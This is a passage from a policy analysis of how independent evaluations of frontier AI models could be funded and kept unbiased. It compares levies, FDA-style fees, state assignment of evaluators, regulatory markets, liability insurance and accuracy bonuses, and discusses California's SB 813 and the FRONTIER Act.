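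Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy because a company that builds its own data centres would pay a lot, while one that rents the same computing power could record most of the cost as an operating expense and pay very little. The FRONTIER Act's definition of spending would work better. It includes what a company spends on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether or not its accountants treat the money as capital. In the bill, however, the definition only determines which companies are regulated.

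Koivula and Tlaie want to build on the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started in 2023 with more than $10 million. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. The fund pays for safety research, so it is evidence that rival developers can pool money, but not that they would let the fund's managers choose who tests their next model.

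Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists thinks governments should also pay into the fund, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She fears that AI auditing will repeat the mistakes of bond rating before 2008, and wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. Anthropic has also backed pooled funding, most recently when it hired Accenture. Public money would make the fund less dependent on developers but expose it to government budget cuts.

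The weak point of a voluntary fund is that developers can stay out or leave. A company that stays out saves up to $50 million and still benefits if testing of other companies' models makes the public trust AI more. A company that has joined can threaten to leave if it dislikes the fund's choice of evaluator. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, would also have to decide whether money from a fund they paid into counts as theirs.

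### Who subsidises whom

Suppose three developers have yearly revenues of $40 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. The largest releases four models a year and the others release three each. Testing each model costs the fund $600,000, which is roughly the direct cost of the four-week evaluation with the larger token allowance. The fund therefore needs $6 million a year for the ten models. The table shows what each developer would pay under three kinds of levy, in millions of dollars.

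| Developer | Cost of its own tests | Flat fee | Share of revenue | Half by revenue, half by number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.20 |
| Medium | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Small | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.15 |

Under a flat fee, the two smaller companies each pay $200,000 more than their tests cost, which covers $400,000 of the largest company's testing. The smallest also pays 0.04% of its revenue, eight times the largest company's rate. Under a levy of 0.01% of revenue, the largest company instead subsidises the other two. It pays $1.6 million more than its tests cost, which covers $1.3 million of testing for the smallest company and $300,000 for the medium one.

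The second subsidy is easier to defend, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous and the public benefits from the test. But with this subsidy, a developer may care little about what its tests cost. If the smallest company releases a fourth model, the fund spends another $600,000, but that company's bill rises by only $50,000, or by $325,000 with the mixed levy. Charging entirely by the number of tests would remove the subsidy but give every developer a reason to describe a new model as a minor update.

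A levy on revenue is also the most fragile of the three if membership is voluntary. If the largest developer leaves and the rate stays the same, the fund's income falls from $6 million to $2 million, but testing the other two companies' models still costs $3.6 million. With a flat fee, the fund would still have $4 million, which is enough. A company that provides two thirds of the money therefore has a lot of influence over the fund, even without a seat on its board. Making the levy compulsory would remove most of that influence.

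### What drug companies pay their regulator

The longest-running precedent is American drug regulation, where companies have paid fees since 1992 to the FDA, which reviews their products. The fee for a new drug application with clinical data is more than $4 million, and companies also pay a yearly fee for approved products. Small companies can have the fee waived for their first application.

Drug companies' fees cover around two thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs. Fees from all industries, including medical devices and tobacco, provide nearly half of the agency's budget. A drug company can't choose its reviewer, and the application fee doesn't depend on the decision. The money has paid for many more reviewers, and reviews that often took two years or more before 1992 now usually take about a year. This is the best evidence that charging an industry for its own oversight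 can shorten delays, and the time saved would be worth far more to a frontier model's developer than the fee.

Critics say the fees have given the industry too much influence. Donald Light, Joel Lexchin and Jonathan Darrow argued in 2013 that the fees had skewed the FDA's funding and limited its ability to protect people from serious side effects. Until 2002, the agency could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, which supports part of this complaint. Defenders reply that a company can't buy an approval and that patients would wait longer for good drugs without the fees.

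Any capture probably comes less from individual payments than from the renewal of the fee programme, which expires every five years. Before Congress renews it, the FDA negotiates its terms with the industry, including the target dates that may have led to riskier approvals. An AI levy could avoid this with a permanent formula and no role for developers in setting the evaluators' deadlines. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum. This rule is worth copying because it stops industry money from replacing public money altogether.

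### Letting the state assign evaluators

California is considering a more direct way to take the choice of evaluator away from developers. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from four experts. The experts suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Their recommendations would also make independent testing compulsory throughout training and deployment, under baseline standards set by the state, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

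The proposal responds to a complaint from evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. State Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears the same from evaluators who want developers to let them back in. If the state assigned evaluators, they would not lose work for writing a harsh report. Developers could still be slow to provide access, so the state would have to regulate that too.

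Random assignment worked in Gujarat as part of a larger package, but the auditors there all did much the same job. An AI evaluator that is good at biology may be useless at testing hacking skill. The state could choose at random among those qualified in each subject, but if there were only two and one had a conflict of interest, only one would be left. Officials who chose evaluators themselves could match skills better, but they could also pass over an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the government.

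The group also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud service. A 10% surcharge would add $22,000 to the price of a $220,000 evaluation, and none of it would go to the evaluator. That hardly matters if testing is compulsory, but a surcharge on voluntary tests would discourage testing that the state wants to encourage. A levy on AI spending would not have this effect.

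These are recommendations and not law. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models, which are separate parts of the package.

### Regulatory markets and the danger of lenient competition

Gillian Hadfield, one of the four California experts, is also the best-known advocate of leaving more of the choice to a market. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) describes the idea as a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to pursue them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators, which compete for clients and may have powers to impose fines or require audits.

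This approach is attractive because officials don't have to write detailed technical rules for systems they understand less well than the developers do, and private regulators can change their methods as the technology changes. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces a related proposal, "private governance", to the policy writer Dean Ball. The nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Under Fathom's version, private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) check developers against standards set by the government.

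Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom argues that the government can prevent this by revoking a verifier's licence when its work doesn't hold up in practice. Most current proposals would still let the developer choose and pay the verifier, which AI Frontiers considers the proposals' key flaw.

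A developer can gain much more from a lenient verifier than from a cheap one. Suppose a strict verifier finds problems that delay 20% of releases, a lenient one delays only 5%, and each delay costs the developer $30 million. The lenient verifier saves the developer an average of $4.5 million per release, more than 20 times the $220,000 fee in the earlier example. New York's licensed garages faced the same temptation for much smaller sums.

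The threat of losing a licence can offset a verifier's incentive to be lenient, but only if the threat is credible. If the licence is worth $30 million to the verifier and leniency brings in an extra $2 million a year, honesty is more profitable only if leniency raises the annual chance of losing the licence by at least 7 percentage points. Serious AI failures may be too rare or too hard to trace to create that much risk, so the regulator would have to recheck some of the verifiers' work instead of waiting for a disaster to reveal leniency.

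### What the laws and bills say

California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, allows developers to pay their own independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the party it assesses, as long as no payment depends on the results. The IVO must be operationally independent of that party and must not answer to its managers. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes every IVO on the state's list can choose not to use one.

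Under SB 813, a designated independent verification organization (IVO) must report yearly to the state on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, but it doesn't have to report its findings about clients. When someone sues a developer, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. An earlier version of the bill would have shielded certified developers from liability. The legislature passed the bill without that shield, although AI Frontiers says the bill failed.

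AB 1405, signed the same day, covers AI auditors more broadly. From 2029 they must register with the state before doing any audit needed to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). They can't take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't audit their own earlier work, or assign anyone who worked for the client within the past 12 months and was responsible there for the subject of the audit.

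The law also bars auditors from negotiating for a job with the client during an audit, and the state can remove violators from the register, according to CalMatters. A regulator might examine a relationship like Accenture's consulting business with Anthropic under these rules. But a voluntary test of a model's biology skills is probably not an audit required by law, so much of today's pre-release testing may fall outside these rules.

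Newsom has since brought some of the work forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the state must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027. Connecticut has a pilot under which the state can approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help developers in court, and Virginia is studying the idea. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to have an audit every year, but it also leaves them to hire the auditor.

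The FRONTIER Act would do most to change who sees the results. It would sort companies into two tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the lower tier at revenues above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Companies in this tier would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on what the audit found.

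The upper tier covers companies with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. These companies would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether their safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days, and the government could review the redactions if officials thought they went too far.

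The bill would also let the government order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, somewhat like the back-checks in Gujarat. The government wouldn't have to pick cases at random or use a different IVO, but regulations could add both requirements. The ban on fees that depend on results covers the yearly compliance auditors, but for IVOs the bill leaves conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding to later regulations.

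A shortage of IVOs could make this expensive. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the government first licensing one with room for a client. If only one IVO had a licence by that deadline, they would all need to hire it, as in the bargaining example where the fee for a $2 million test reached $49 million. The government's auditors would report every year on the number and capacity of IVOs, which might reveal a shortage but would not cap the price.

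The bill doesn't require developers to wait for an IVO's report before releasing a model, so ordinary assessments would add little delay cost. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The bill already charges developers a compulsory fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could extend that fee to pay for the assessments, which would turn the plan into pooled funding.

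LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July 2026. In September Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called for a committee vote. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would override the audit duty in Illinois, but California's rules for auditors might survive because the bill mainly stops states from imposing obligations on developers.

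### Putting insurers' money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the developer's choice of verifier with compulsory liability insurance. The developer would pay a premium, and the insurer would decide how much testing it needed before setting the price. The insurer could use its own staff or hire an evaluator. If the assessment understated the risk, the insurer would lose its own money on claims.

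Suppose an insurer sells a developer $1 billion of cover, and a thorough test would cut the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount from 2% to 1%. The test would save the insurer $10 million a year in expected claims, so spending $500,000 on the test would be worthwhile. The insurer would have no reason to hire a lenient evaluator, because a flattering report wouldn't reduce the claims. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would make an IVO immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe that it failed to foresee.

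The worst losses, however, could exceed any insurer's capital. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but if the policy is limited to $1 billion, the insurer's expected payout is only $1 million. A $5 million test that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year but the insurer's expected payout by only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it. Removing the limit wouldn't help much, because an insurer with $10 billion would go bankrupt long before it had paid the full $100 billion.

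Koivula and Tlaie make a related point about systemic risk. A car insurer can cover millions of drivers because they don't all crash on the same day. But several AI developers could have the same flaw, or one model could harm customers all over the world at once. Claims would then arrive together, when an insurer is least able to pay them.

Insurers would also struggle to learn from experience. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year, an insurer that believes it is 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a claim. During that time it can undercut more careful rivals and look more efficient. Its capital is still at risk, but the managers who set the price may have collected their bonuses and left before a disaster happens.

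The American nuclear industry's insurance scheme offers a partial solution. Operators carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all of them must contribute to a further pool of roughly $16 billion, so each has a reason to care about safety at the others. AI developers could form a similar pool, although there are far fewer of them, and victims or taxpayers would still bear any costs beyond the pool.

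Insurance would probably work best for smaller and more frequent harms, such as an agent breaking into a company's computers. Even then, it would depend on courts or legislators holding developers responsible, because an insurer has nothing to cover if nobody can sue. Insurance could also leave the public less informed than the other designs would. An insurer that has paid for a good assessment has a commercial reason to keep it from competitors, so the law would have to require insurers to share serious findings with the government.

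### Vigilant incentives

Bova and colleagues ask how a government should pay private regulators so that they invest in finding unsafe behaviour. In their model, low-quality regulators never catch unsafe companies. High-quality regulators spend 1 unit more on staff and tools, and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example.

AI companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only when the regulator is high-quality. An unsafe company develops its technology faster and may win the market, but it risks a disaster. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow down, to half the speed of a safe company in the main example.

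The government can either pay the regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches, or pay it by default, in which case the regulator loses the money if it misses an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call the second option vigilant incentives. The table shows the regulator's result, calculated from their formulas with a payment of 1.2 units.

| How the companies behave | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
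|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under a bounty, a high-quality regulator deters the companies from misbehaving, finds nothing to report and loses 1 unit, so it would have done better by not trying. Under vigilant incentives, the same regulator keeps its payment and makes 0.2, while a low-quality one loses the payment and makes nothing. In this row, vigilant incentives favour high quality whenever the payment exceeds the extra cost of 1 unit.

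Bova and colleagues then model how behaviour changes over time in a population of 50 companies and 50 regulators that tend to copy their more successful peers. They focus on cases where society would prefer companies to be safe but competition pushes them to take risks. With bounties, regulators stop investing and the companies stay unsafe, while with vigilant incentives many regulators become high-quality and companies often behave safely.

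The improvement is only partial. When all companies are safe, as in the first row of the table, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2, six times as much as a high-quality one. Regulators can therefore become complacent after a long period without problems, and unsafe companies can return. Raising the payment encourages more regulators to invest, but it can also lead them to slow down companies whose risks are worth taking.

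In the model, direct government regulation removes more unsafe behaviour than the market does. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market when the risks are uncertain, because private regulators stop investing when they can't deter companies, which spares some harmless projects. This result assumes that a government regulator would keep enforcing the rules even when it couldn't deter companies. The market also looks less attractive when a disaster would hurt many people outside the industry. As the model includes more of this harm, overregulation matters less and larger payments become easier to justify.

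The scheme needs a government that can discover what private regulators missed, and a government that could do that reliably could do much of the testing itself. Spot checks might be enough, and they are cheaper than testing everything. Bova and colleagues also warn that businesses might not want to enter a market where one missed flaw could cost them most of their income. They leave open who would pay, but a levy on developers would be a natural source of funding.

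### Paying for accuracy without paying for a result

Vigilant incentives seem to conflict with the rule that an evaluator's pay must not depend on its findings. Versions of that rule appear in SB 813, the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits and the September open letter. It exists mainly to stop developers from rewarding favourable findings. Under vigilant incentives, the government pays the regulator and takes the money back only when other evidence shows that the regulator missed something.

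Yet pay that depends on missed flaws can influence what the evaluator reports. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 and must return it if a flaw appears after a clean report. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, a clean report has an expected cost of $20,000 and a warning costs nothing, so it will be tempted to warn about everything. Readers would soon ignore the warnings, and the developer might delay good models for no reason.

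The FRONTIER Act has a similar bias, because the government would revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, but the developer had failed to act. This amounts to a vigilant incentive that uses the licence instead of the fee. It encourages the IVO to warn too often, and this is unlikely to exactly offset the IVO's incentive to warn too rarely in order to keep the developer as a client.

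Pay for accuracy can remove the bias if it penalises false alarms as well as missed flaws. Suppose the evaluator states a probability r that a later check will confirm a serious flaw. A pooled fund then pays a bonus of

$50,000 × (1 − (r − x)²),

where x is 1 if the check confirms a flaw and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator that believes the chance is 20% expects $42,000 if it says so. It expects $40,000 if it says there is no chance and $37,500 if it says 50%, so honesty pays best. The bonus depends on whether the evaluator was right, and neither good nor bad news earns more by itself.

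SB 813 forbids an IVO to accept terms that make any payment conditional "on the results of their assessment". An accuracy bonus satisfies the purpose of this rule, but a cautious lawyer might think the wording prohibits it. Legislators could add an exception for payments from a neutral body that rise only when the evaluator is more accurate. They should not let developers offer such bonuses, because a developer could dispute every warning as a false alarm.

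The bonus, like back-checks, suits only the parts of an evaluation that someone else can repeat. For open-ended attempts to break a model's safeguards, the fund would do better to pay a flat fee that covers thorough work and have a second team review the records.
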